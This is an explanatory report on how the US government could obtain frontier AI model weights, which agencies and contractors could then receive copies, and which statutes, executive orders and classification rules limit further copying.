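# Who could receive an AI model's weights after the US government obtains them, and what limits further copying

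## What does it mean for a government to hold a model's weights?

Once trained, a large AI model is a file of numbers called weights, or parameters. A language model such as Anthropic's Claude turns text into numbers, runs them through a long series of multiplications with the weights, and turns the result back into text. The file contains everything the model learned in training, including its tendency to refuse some requests. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model, so the companies that build the strongest American models keep the weights secret and sell access to the models instead.

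The US government is a customer of AI developers, and it may come to want more than a customer's access. It could obtain its own copy of a model's weights by purchase, agreement or legal order, and then run the model without asking the developer. It could also share the weights with other agencies, contractors, national laboratories, or allies such as the other members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Who could lawfully receive a copy, and whether the developer could stop or even notice the sharing, depends first on exactly what the government has.

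### What a copy costs

A model's weights cost almost nothing to copy, even when the model was expensive to train. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that training a frontier model cost about $100 million and that models then in development would cost about $1 billion (Grogan, *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, 2026).

Take a model with 2 trillion parameters. (The figure is an illustration, since the leading US developers do not publish the sizes of their models.) At one byte per parameter the file is 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes. Network engineers count in bits, eight to the byte, so the file is 16 trillion bits long. A 10-gigabit link, ordinary equipment in a data center, carries 10 billion bits a second:

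16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

Some developers store each parameter in two bytes, which doubles the file size and transfer time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone may download, has 671 billion parameters, according to Grogan. At one byte each, they would take about nine minutes to transfer over the same link. Either file fits on a pocket-sized drive.

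Someone who copies a model's weights needs only computers to run the model, whereas someone who photocopies the blueprint of a jet engine still has to build the engine. A copy of a copy is as good as the first. Copying also leaves the original unchanged, so a developer can't tell from its own file that somebody has duplicated the government's. This differs from giving up steel under a government order, where the company can count what is missing.

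A holder also needs software and chips to run the weights. The software must be written for that model's design, and if the design is secret, the holder needs some of the developer's own code, which is tiny compared with the weights. To answer at a useful speed, the model must fit in the memory of AI chips. Holding 2 terabytes takes eleven chips with 192 gigabytes each. Two eight-chip servers would be enough, with some room left for the working memory that each conversation needs. Serving thousands of officials at once takes far more chips. Still, a defense ministry or a large laboratory could readily afford hardware on this scale.

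### Three kinds of custody

Press releases and news stories tend to describe an agency as having "access" to a model. This can mean any of three arrangements, which differ greatly in what the agency could do next.

The simplest way for a government to use a model is remote querying, which doesn't give it the weights. An official sends a question to a data center run by the developer or its cloud provider and gets back an answer. The developer can log the use, refuse a request, replace the model overnight or switch the service off. In the summer of 2026, US officials ordered Anthropic to limit foreign access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*). By July 1 the Commerce Department had allowed the models to return (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key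 Anthropic models*). Such an order works because the developer still controls the service. In June, the news site Nextgov also ran a headline about parts of the National Security Agency losing access to Mythos 5 amid a separate dispute with the Pentagon. That wording fits a remote service better than a file on the agency's own disks.

A managed installation goes further. The model runs on a government network, perhaps in a classified facility with no connection to the public internet, while the developer or a cloud firm operates it. The weights have left the developer's premises, but the operator's staff keep the administrator accounts and the encryption keys, and agency users can only send questions and read answers. The military seems to have used Claude for classified work in roughly this way. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* described Claude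 in February 2026 as the only model then in use on the military's classified systems, and traced its use in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, to Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, a software company with large defense contracts. Axios did not report who held the keys, which matters more than where the servers are. An agency that owns the building could in principle take the disks, and if it also had the keys, or if nobody had encrypted the disks, it would have a usable copy of the weights.

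A government holds a model's weights when it has a plaintext copy, which it can read, run, alter and duplicate without anyone else's key or permission. Only a plaintext copy allows free copying. The developer also loses any practical control over use, because the government can train the model to stop refusing requests and can run it without the company's servers. If a usage policy still applies, the developer would have to enforce it in court. Grogan argues that a government holding the weights commands the capability "on its own terms", without depending on a vendor's policies, finances or cleared personnel. The essay is a polemic and is mainly about models whose weights are already public, but this argument also applies to a secret model. However, the copy doesn't include the developer's later improvements, and the developer's next model may overtake it within months, so a government that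 wanted to stay at the frontier would have to obtain newer weights from the developer.

In news reports, "access" usually means remote querying or a managed installation, and readers can't infer anything from the word about who could copy the weights.

### Some terms from the law of secrecy

US officials classify information at three levels according to the harm they would expect from its disclosure: Confidential (damage to national security), Secret (serious damage) and Top Secret (exceptionally grave damage). They may classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone else produces for it. A company's commercial weights on its own servers are therefore not ordinarily classified, though a copy in government hands could be.

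A clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that a person is eligible to see information up to a given level. To see any particular piece of it, the person must also have a need-to-know, meaning that whoever holds the information has judged that they need it for official work.

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) sits below the classified levels. It is material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy tells agencies to protect or to share only within limits. Companies' confidential business data often qualifies. A trade secret is information that has value because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Unreleased weights fit this definition closely. Developers worry about copies because information that becomes generally known is no longer a trade secret.

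The labels can overlap. One set of weights might be a trade secret at the company, controlled unclassified information (CUI) at the first agency to receive it, and Top Secret at another agency that has trained it further on intelligence reports.

### The Defense Production Act

A government that cannot get a copy of a model's weights by agreement needs a legal power to demand one. US officials have threatened to use the Defense Production Act of 1950 against an AI developer. This Korean War statute lets the president direct private industry for the national defense.

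Title I of the Defense Production Act contains its compulsory powers, which Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, divides into two. The government can put its order ahead of those of a company's other customers, which agencies do routinely. It can also require a company to accept a contract, and it can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary. This second power is worded very broadly, but Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former military appeals judge, for the finding that presidents have barely used allocation since the Korean War.

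Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government collect information from companies, subject to a confidentiality clause. President Biden used it in 2023, in an executive order since rescinded, to make AI developers report on their training runs, safety tests and weights, though they did not have to deliver the weights. Title III is the spending power, and CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reported that President Trump turned to the Act in October 2026 for a $150 million effort to raise fuel production.

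Title II of the Act let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed it to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. It would have been the title best suited to seizing weights. An official who wanted weights under the present Act would have to describe the handover as a contract or an allocation.

The remaining powers are also close to a deadline. Congress had extended the Act to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The stopgap funding text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the date to December 11, and Smith's *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026) reports that the president signed the stopgap on September 2. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes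 a separate bill that would add five years. Without a further extension, most of the Act's powers will lapse within the week. Congress has let them lapse before and then revived them, as recently as October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

### The ultimatum of February 2026

Anthropic's contract with the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, barred using Claude for lethal autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On February 24, he met Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and gave the company until February 27 to accept that term.

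Axios reported that the Pentagon made two threats at the meeting. It would either cut ties with Anthropic and declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that endanger military systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company tailor its model to military needs. Sources for Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) described the second threat slightly differently, saying the Pentagon would use the software with or without the company's consent.

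Hegseth wanted new terms of use. He may also have wanted a retrained model, since a senior official told Axios that the idea was to force Anthropic to adapt Claude "without any safeguards". None of these accounts mentions a handover of weights, and Rozenshtein, writing the day after the meeting, analysed only the other two demands. He thought the dispute over terms was contested, but that the Act's broad allocation language favoured the government. He thought the government had a weaker case for forced retraining, because a retrained model resembles a new product and the Act does not clearly let the government order a company to make something it does not already make.

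A demand for weights would fall between the other two demands. The file already exists, which helps the government because nobody would have to build anything. But the Act's regulations let a company refuse an order for "an item not supplied" unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, and a developer that sells only its model's answers could reply that it has never supplied the weights to anyone. An official might still prefer to demand the weights, since a government with a plaintext copy could ignore the terms of use and retrain the model itself.

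The Pentagon had threatened to take the model on its own terms, but after Anthropic refused on February 26, the department carried out its other threat and moved to remove Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on the later court opinion, reports that Hegseth formally determined on March 3 that Claude presented a supply chain risk. On March 6, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

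Hegseth made the designations under two different laws, and the courts have split over them. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). That worry is about dependence on a vendor, and a plaintext copy of the weights would remove much of it. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation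 of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

Anthropic asked the appeals court on October 13 to reconsider. It argues that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's summary of the petition, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. Neither designation rests on the Defense Production Act, and neither lawsuit is about weights.

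### Has the government ever compelled a transfer?

As of December 5, 2026, the US government is not publicly known to have forced a developer to hand over a frontier model's weights. No public order under the Defense Production Act followed the February ultimatum. The OpenAI weights at Los Alamos National Laboratory were installed by agreement.

A classified order would leave no public trace, so the absence of reports is weak evidence that no secret transfers have occurred. The government could also compel a transfer without issuing an order. Rozenshtein observed that Hegseth did not have to win in court so long as the threat was credible enough to change the company's behavior. A developer that gave up its weights under such a threat would probably sign a contract, so the transfer would be voluntary on paper.

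## Which other agencies could receive the weights, and under what rules?

If a US agency obtains a plaintext copy of a frontier model's weights, by contract or under pressure, the most likely next recipients are other US agencies, which already have secure networks and cleared staff. Both the president and Congress have told agencies to share AI more widely. The rules that could stop an agency from sharing the weights exist to protect government secrets and Americans' privacy, and they give the developer no part in the decision.

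### The push to share

The broadest instruction is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5. It applies to a "national security enterprise" made up of the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that uses national security systems or has "a national security role". That last phrase could cover much of the cabinet. The memorandum is addressed to the secretaries of State, the Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security, among others.

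Section 2(b) directs agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI where they can. Where security or the mission rules that out, they may use customized AI or build their own. The next sentence requires agencies to make "such technologies" available across the enterprise "where possible". Because this follows the sentence on customized and in-house AI, "such technologies" may mean only those. On that reading, an agency should share a model it has retrained for intelligence work, but the memorandum has no instruction on sharing the vendor's original weights. On a broader reading, the phrase covers all the AI mentioned in the paragraph, including commercial AI. An official who prefers the broader reading runs little risk of a lawsuit, because section 7(c) denies outsiders any right to enforce the memorandum.

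Section 4(f) of the memorandum gave the director of national intelligence, the secretaries of War and Energy and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to "initiate joint AI data and model exchanges, accessible across multiple enclaves" (separately secured networks). The memorandum allows an exchange to be either a library from which each agency downloads weights, which would create more copies, or a set of models that one agency hosts and the others query, which would not.

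The 120 days ran out on October 3. It is unclear what the agencies had built by early December. They could have "initiated" an exchange with little more than a plan and a pilot project, and the memorandum does not require them to announce it. A classified annex was also due within 90 days, and it could contain sharing instructions that the public will never see. A roadmap for giving every part of the enterprise enough computing power had the same deadline. The roadmap matters for copying because an agency without AI chips has little use for the weights.

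NSPM-11 doesn't require any agency to hold weights, however. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, describes the memorandum as a way to manage dependence on technology that the government "did not design, cannot replicate". The tools he lists are large contracts, several competing vendors and a ban on vendor "kill switches". Agencies could use all of these while developers kept the weights. But the memorandum pushes for wide use of frontier models, and an agency that had a plaintext copy of the weights could cite that goal as a reason to pass the copy on.

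### A statute that names weights

Congress went further than the president in one respect, because it wrote the word "weights" into law. Section 6602 of the annual defense act, enacted in December 2025 and reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), applies to the intelligence community, the group of eighteen agencies that includes the NSA and the CIA. (AGORA is a database of AI laws and policies.)

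By December 18, 2026, the community's chief information officer must identify AI systems that its agencies commonly use and could reuse without much modification. Each agency's chief AI officer must then adopt a policy to promote sharing the components of those systems, "including models and model weights, whether agency-developed or procured".

The words "or procured" seem to cover a vendor's weights if the agency has obtained them. An agency that pays only to query a model has no weights to share. A compelled transfer would probably count as procurement too, at least if officials ordered it as a contract under the Defense Production Act.

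A developer could argue that "custom-developed" applies to everything in the full phrase "any custom-developed code and other key technical components", which would exclude a commercial product. The word "procured" doesn't defeat this argument, because agencies procure custom work as well as finished products. But "other key technical components" reads more naturally as a separate item, and a general-purpose frontier model is the sort of system that many agencies could reuse unmodified.

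The duty to share is also limited. Each agency must have a policy that promotes sharing "to the extent practical" and protects intelligence sources and methods, but it need not give a file to any particular agency. The section covers sharing only within the intelligence community, and it does not override the vendor's contract. Congress told the chief information officer to supply template contract terms on data rights, which suggests it expected each contract to settle what the agency may share. An agency that obtained weights by order might have no negotiated terms to consult.

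The first deadline could slip because the chief information officer has to coordinate the list with a community-wide chief AI officer. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reported in July that it was unclear whether anyone held that post.

### If the copy is classified

Executive Order 13526 governs classified information throughout the executive branch, and the National Archives' Information Security Oversight Office oversees the order. Under it, anyone who sees classified information must have a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know.

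A State Department rule reproduced by FindLaw describes the former "third-agency rule", which required an agency to get the originating agency's approval before passing on that agency's classified information. Section 4.1(i) of the current order reversed this default. An agency may now pass classified information to another agency, or to a cleared "U.S. entity" such as a state government or company, without the originator's consent. The recipients must meet the three access conditions, and the originator must not have marked the material as needing its approval.

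This allows weights to pass through a chain of agencies. If the CIA obtained and classified a copy, it could give the weights to the FBI, which could give them to the Department of Homeland Security without telling the CIA. The order counts the whole Defense Department as one agency, so the NSA, which is part of that department, could give the weights to the Army or the Navy without this counting as a transfer between agencies. The exception is information about intelligence sources and methods, which is subject to separate directives.

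The originating agency can stop such a chain of transfers with a marking called originator control, or ORCON. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* lists guidance on it dating from 2012. The originator in this system is an agency, so a developer can't mark its own weights. It can only bargain for the first agency to mark them, and that agency can later approve any transfer without consulting the company. The marking would help the developer when the agency has its own reasons not to share the copy, such as wanting to buy the developer's next model.

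A compartment, which the order calls a special access program, is stricter and restricts information to a list of people that should be "reasonably small". The official who creates one must find that the threat to the information, or its vulnerability, is exceptional and that the ordinary rules for its level of classification are not enough. Frontier weights could plausibly qualify, since a spy who took the file would have the whole capability. Only the attorney general, the director of national intelligence, the secretaries of defense, energy, homeland security and state, and their principal deputies may create a program without the president's authorization. The secretary of commerce, whose department tests frontier models, would need that authorization.

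A compartment around the weights can be compatible with NSPM-11's aim of wide use. Need-to-know was a test for documents, which people use by reading them. The order defines access as "the ability or opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information", but a person would gain little knowledge by reading 2 trillion numbers. Analysts need the model's answers, and only the engineers who run the servers need the file. An agency could therefore restrict the file to a dozen people while thousands query the model. Section 4.1 does not require this, and an agency head could equally decide that another agency's engineers need their own copy.

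An agency could share even a marked or compartmented copy in an emergency. When there is an imminent threat to life, or in defense of the homeland, section 4.2(b) lets an agency head disclose classified information, including information under originator control, to people who would otherwise be ineligible. The agency must disclose as little as it can, to as few people as it can, and promptly report the disclosure to the originator. Recipients could not run the model with only a small part of its weights, so disclosing as little as possible would usually mean letting them query the model without giving them the weights.

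Agency heads must also control how their staff reproduce, transmit and destroy classified information, so an agency with good records should know how many copies it has made. The order does not require the agency to tell the company.

### When do weights become classified?

These rules don't apply to every copy on a classified network, because a commercial model can run on a Top Secret system while its weights remain an unclassified file. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, set out how they should decide an AI system's classification status in *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An official with original classification authority makes the decision, and the system must run on equipment approved for the data it handles, the data it could reveal and "the capabilities that the AI itself reveals". A model that is good at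 breaking into networks could therefore be placed on classified equipment because of that ability, even if it has never processed classified data.

If an agency trains a model further on secret documents, Directive 505 requires its chief AI officer to judge whether the model has a reasonable potential to reveal or recreate the classified data it has been exposed to. If it does, its outputs by default take the highest classification and the most restrictive markings of all that data. Every answer could therefore fall under originator control because of one such document in a training set of a million.

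The directive sets this rule for outputs. It would be odd to protect the weights that produce them any less, so an agency that wanted to share a model retrained on marked documents would probably need the consent of each agency whose documents were used. An agency does not need that consent to share the original weights, so it could still send an unmodified copy if it had kept one.

### How other agencies would learn of the copy

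Intelligence agencies have a separate system for finding and requesting each other's information, under Intelligence Community Directive 501. According to Nextgov's *DNI releases new information-sharing policy* (2009), each agency appoints senior officials as stewards, who weigh the risks and decide whether to release an item. ODNI's *Information Sharing and Audit Data* states that stewards have a "responsibility to provide", while authorized staff have a responsibility to discover what might help their mission and to request it.

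This would greatly help an agency that wanted another agency's copy, but the system doesn't seem to cover weights. ODNI describes it as covering "information collected and analysis produced". A vendor's model is a tool that analysts use, and fits neither description well. When ODNI extended the "responsibility to provide" to cover AI in Directive 505, it named the data that AI systems may access and the outputs they produce, but not the models. A steward who refused to hand over weights would therefore have the stronger argument.

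Other directives would make the copy hard to hide from sister agencies. ODNI's *ICD 504* requires intelligence agencies to inventory and catalog all data that they have "collected, acquired, created, held, stored, accessed, and/or used". It was presumably written with intelligence data in mind, but the wording is broad enough to cover a file of weights. Directive 505 deals specifically with AI models and calls for a registry that staff across the intelligence community can search. Every agency must record each of its models there, though the entries only describe the models and don't contain them. Agencies may put sensitive entries in separate registries.

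So an agency could learn from the registry that the NSA held a copy, ask for it, and cite NSPM-11 and the NSA's own policy under section 6602 to support its request. If the NSA agreed, Directive 505 would require the receiving agency to run its own process for approving the model for reuse.

It is unclear whether Directive 505 is still in force. ODNI wrote it to carry out President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, which NSPM-11 rescinded along with "associated guidance". But the directive also cites the National Security Act and other laws as its authority, and NSPM-11 directs agencies to update their policies to match. Most likely, the directive remains in force until the director replaces it.

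### If the copy is unclassified

The Trump administration has set a strong default in favour of sharing unclassified material. Executive Order 14243, signed in March 2025, directs agency heads to ensure that officials whom they or the president designate have prompt access to unclassified agency records, data and software systems, and to remove internal rules that hinder sharing between agencies.

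The order does not distinguish a vendor's material from the agency's own, so it plausibly covers weights on an agency's unclassified server. However, its stated purpose is to help officials find waste, fraud and abuse, which is a poor reason to obtain weights. An official looking for improper payments might want to use a frontier model, but could do so without taking the weights. The order also applies only as far as other law allows, and a developer would cite the laws that protect trade secrets.

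In April 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which tells agencies to share custom-developed AI code, including models and weights, with one another. Federal source-code policy defines custom-developed code as code that was first produced under a government contract or that the government paid for in full. That would include a model that a contractor built for the Department of Veterans Affairs, but not a frontier model that its developer trained with investors' money and then licensed to an agency.

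Further training makes the boundary less clear. If a civilian agency paid to adapt a licensed model, the government might have fully funded the adjustments but not the original weights. Engineers can sometimes store the adjustments in a small separate file, which the agency could share by itself. The recipient would then need its own licensed copy of the original model. If the training changes all the weights, the agency has no separate file of adjustments to share.

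M-25-21 also leaves out national security systems. NSPM-11 refers to M-25-21 as guidance for other systems and orders a separate policy for national security systems, which should match M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". M-25-21 is therefore little help to an intelligence agency that wants to pass on a vendor's weights, and section 6602 is the more useful authority.

### Do the rules on collected intelligence apply?

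A developer looking for a legal obstacle might turn to Executive Order 12333, the main authority on how intelligence agencies collect, keep and share information about Americans. Section 2.3, quoted in *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026), allows agencies to do this "only in accordance with procedures" that the attorney general has approved. The order protects "United States persons", who include citizens, permanent residents and most companies incorporated in the United States.

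The leading US developers are companies of that kind, so one of them could argue that its weights are information about a US person. The argument is weak because the weights, though they belong to the company, describe patterns in text and images rather than the company's affairs. An agency would say that it had acquired a product, like a database program. Even if the developer won that argument, it might not help much, because the Defense Department's procedures, as Feldman describes them, generally let staff share information about US persons with trained recipients who need it.

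People whose details are in the training data have a better claim. In late 2024 guidance, reproduced in AGORA's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024), government lawyers concluded that acquiring a model "does not, by itself, generally constitute" collection of the data that trained it. Whether it counts as collection depends on whether the agency can access the training data in its original form, and whether it has the authority and the intention to do so.

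The lawyers defined acquisition by how an agency hosts or accesses a model. A model counts as acquired if, for example, it runs on government equipment. The definition doesn't depend on whether the vendor agreed, so it seems to cover weights an agency obtained by order as well as weights it bought. Weights that US spies took from a foreign laboratory would instead be ordinary collected intelligence. The procedures don't apply to parts of the government outside the intelligence community, such as the Commerce Department's testing center.

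Feldman notes that models can repeat passages of their training data word for word, especially ones that appeared often or contained unusual sequences. A holder of the plaintext weights is well placed to look for such passages, because it can run as many prompts as its computers allow and no company will cut it off. Under the guidance, if a prompt returns information that the agency did not already hold, and an analyst saves or uses it, the agency should presume that it has collected that information. The privacy rules then apply to what the analyst saved. The weights themselves don't count as a collected file unless the agency acquired the model to recover the data inside it.

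If an agency trains the model on its own intelligence, however, it must follow its privacy procedures, and it should consult the Justice Department and ODNI before using anything obtained under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The lawyers also said that their guidance does not authorize an agency to share a model trained or augmented with collected information, either inside or outside the intelligence community. Any proposal to share one needs "separate consideration".

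Feldman, a law student at Yale, argues that the procedures don't work when agencies apply them to such a model. Under the Defense Department's version, anyone who shares a large volume of unevaluated information about Americans needs a senior official to certify that a smaller amount would not be enough, but an agency can't cut a model down to share less of the information. On Feldman's reading, anyone who used the model would need clearance to see the entire training set, even if the model never revealed any of it. If the agency later had to delete a single document, it might have to discard the whole model, since nobody can reliably remove one document's influence without retraining.

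The guidance applies the procedures only "where applicable", and Feldman concedes that an agency could read this as allowing discretion, but he thinks cautious agency lawyers won't rely on that reading. He considers this caution excessive because output filters and privacy-protecting training methods can greatly reduce the risk that a model repeats personal data. He proposes a safe harbor for models that pass tests for this risk, which would make derivative models easier to share.

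Feldman predicts that agencies will, out of caution, avoid retraining models and instead connect them to a searchable database of intelligence, which leaves the weights unchanged. An agency could then pass on the weights without sending any of the intelligence. For now, the privacy rules therefore restrict sharing of retrained models much more than sharing of the developer's original.

The guidance is two years old and refers throughout to Biden-era policies that NSPM-11 has replaced. The lawyers had promised to review it every six months, but Feldman found no published revision. The intelligence community's *AI Ethics* page still listed the guidance in July 2026.

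### What government testers already have

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, already brings several agencies together to work on unreleased models. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, and in May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

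Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Staff from other agencies may take part in the evaluations, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes. Hunton's *Agencies Focus on National Security and AI Directives Pursuant to Executive Orders* lists the taskforce's founding members, who came from the Defense Department, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* attributed to the renegotiation.

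NIST did not disclose who hosts the models or holds the weights. To "provide" a model could mean sending a file, but a developer can just as easily turn off the safeguards on its own servers and give the evaluators an account. Remote querying is more likely for most tests, because evaluators need a model's answers and a company that cooperates voluntarily has good reason to keep its weights. The arrangement for classified tests is less clear. They might use a protected link to the developer's servers or a managed installation in a government facility.

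Under either arrangement, evaluators from a dozen agencies can study the same model without receiving a copy. They leave with test results, which the government may classify and share under the ordinary rules. An unencrypted copy of one of these test versions would be more dangerous than most unencrypted copies, because its holder wouldn't have to train away the refusals.

The NSA has since taken a large part in a newer voluntary testing program. In August one of its top officials said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026), though its deputy director would not name the companies taking part. "Access" here may again mean only an account. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026).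 The White House could also order agencies to delete weights, but it would have to rely on them to find every copy.

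## Which contractor staff could reach the weights?

An order to delete the weights would also have to reach private companies, because agencies rarely run their computers alone. Contractors build networks, operate data centers, test software and connect it to older systems. *Industrial Security* (2026), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports 5,500 classified computer systems in industry. Other contractor employees work inside agencies, on government-owned systems.

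NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, will probably increase this reliance. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) notes that the memorandum calls for high-security AI computing facilities, joint research with willing companies, and a "strategic reserve" of private-sector AI specialists to help agencies as needed. NSPM-11 does not explain how the reserve would work, and a specialist on loan from one AI developer could work on a rival's weights.

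The memorandum also tells agencies to write contracts that prevent any company from disabling or materially changing an AI system the agencies rely on. That gives an agency a reason to keep the developer's staff away from the servers, but whoever replaces them will need much the same administrator accounts.

### Who can open the file?

Most contractor employees who work with a model would only send it questions. Their accounts return text and don't let them download the weights. A user could save many answers and train another model to imitate them, but that is slow and produces an imperfect copy.

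Integration engineers, who connect the model to an agency's other software, can usually work through the same kind of account. Installation is the exception, because whoever loads the weights onto new servers and divides them among the chips can copy them.

Engineers who fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular job) need a program that reads and changes the weights. If they work directly on the server, they can probably copy the weights too. An agency can avoid this by running a training service. The engineers submit their examples, the service trains the model, and they get an account to use the new version. Evaluators also need little more than an account for most tests, although some study the numbers inside a model as it runs.

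Administrators have the widest access because they can normally read any file on the machines they manage, including backups. Encrypting the disks protects the weights if someone steals a disk, but it does much less against an administrator of the running server, because the server must decrypt the weights to use them.

### How the government clears a company

If the copy is classified, contractors must follow Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the operating manual of the National Industrial Security Program. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs the program for the Defense Department and 35 other agencies, and GAO estimates that DCSA covers 90 to 95 percent of classified contracts.

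DCSA first decides whether the company itself is eligible for classified information, and grants it a facility clearance if so. This includes checking for foreign ownership, control or influence, using a form on which the company describes its foreign ties. The company's employees then need their own clearances and a need-to-know for the particular material.

Part 117 of the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, defines access almost exactly as Executive Order 13526 does, as being able to gain knowledge of the information. An agency that took this definition literally could worry too much about analysts, who read the model's answers, and too little about administrators, who can copy the weights.

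A cleared company must also have a security officer and a program for detecting insider threats, meaning employees who might misuse their authorized access. DCSA's *ISL 2026-01* (2026), a letter to contractors issued in May, compiles the minimum standards for these programs. These programs matter more for weights than for most secrets because an administrator could copy the 2-terabyte model described earlier in about half an hour.

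None of these checks screens for American competitors. A US developer without troublesome foreign ties can get a facility clearance, and its engineers can get personal clearances.

### How many people and companies have clearances?

GAO reports more than 12,500 cleared facilities. DCSA gives rounder figures of more than 10,000 companies and 13,000 facilities, according to the military news service DVIDS. Some of these facilities, which GAO calls "non-possessing", hold no classified material on site. A company with such a facility can still send cleared administrators to work in a government data center.

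The best recent figure for the number of people comes from a September 2026 meeting of the program's advisory committee. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reported that about 948,000 industry employees were in continuous vetting, the automated record checks that continue after a person's first investigation. The Energy Department, which has its own clearance system, reported nearly 121,000 cleared people. DCSA (2025) gives a much larger figure, about 4.18 million people in continuous vetting, but it includes federal employees.

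Very few of these people would ever have a need-to-know for a frontier model's weights. But so many people hold clearances that an agency could easily find cleared staff at many companies, so requiring a clearance does little by itself to limit who could receive the weights.

The government also reviews cleared companies less often than its rules suggest. Defense Department guidance generally calls for a security review every 12 or 18 months. Reviewing 12,500 facilities every 18 months would take about 8,300 reviews a year, but DCSA did just over 4,600 in fiscal 2025. It documented 815 security violations and more than 1,000 open vulnerabilities that year. GAO held twelve focus groups with DCSA's regional staff, and all twelve groups complained that the center DCSA created in 2019 to take work off regional offices had too few people.

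All of this applies only to classified information. If an agency keeps the developer's original weights on an unclassified server, Part 117 does not require the people who run it to have clearances.

### The rules for another company's secrets

Separate rules protect a company's proprietary data when the government passes it to another company. They arose because agencies hire advisers to help oversee large programs, and the advisers can't do this without seeing what the main contractor delivers. In the defense act for fiscal 2010, Congress let certain support contractors see such data, and the Defense Department issued its final rule in May 2013 (Federal Register, 2013).

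The U.S. Code and the department's rules define support contractors narrowly. A support contractor's main job must be to give the government independent advice or technical help in managing a program, and it can't be affiliated with the program's main contractor or with that contractor's direct competitors. The statute lets a contractor that qualifies use technical data delivered under a contract "notwithstanding any limitation" in the government's license, so the data's owner can't use the license to block that access.

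Support contractors may use the owner's data only for their advisory work, and never to compete for a contract. They must make sure the owner learns of their access within 30 days and, if the owner asks, sign a non-disclosure agreement with it.

These duties appear in a contract clause long numbered DFARS 252.227-7025. (The DFARS is the Defense Department's supplement to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, or FAR, which applies across the government.) Since February 1, 2026, the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation* has required contracting officers to use a nearly identical clause, 252.227-7994, in new contracts. The old clause remains in the published code, and contracts signed before the change may still contain it. The number could change again, because *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026) describes the new texts as a first phase, with formal rulemaking to follow.

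The clause binds ordinary contractors as well as support contractors. It covers government-furnished information that carries a restrictive legend, a standard notice that names the owner and limits what others may do with the material. If software carries a "restricted rights" legend, the recipient may use it only to perform its contract and may not release it to anyone unauthorized without the owner's written permission. The recipient's employees must accept matching obligations before they get access.

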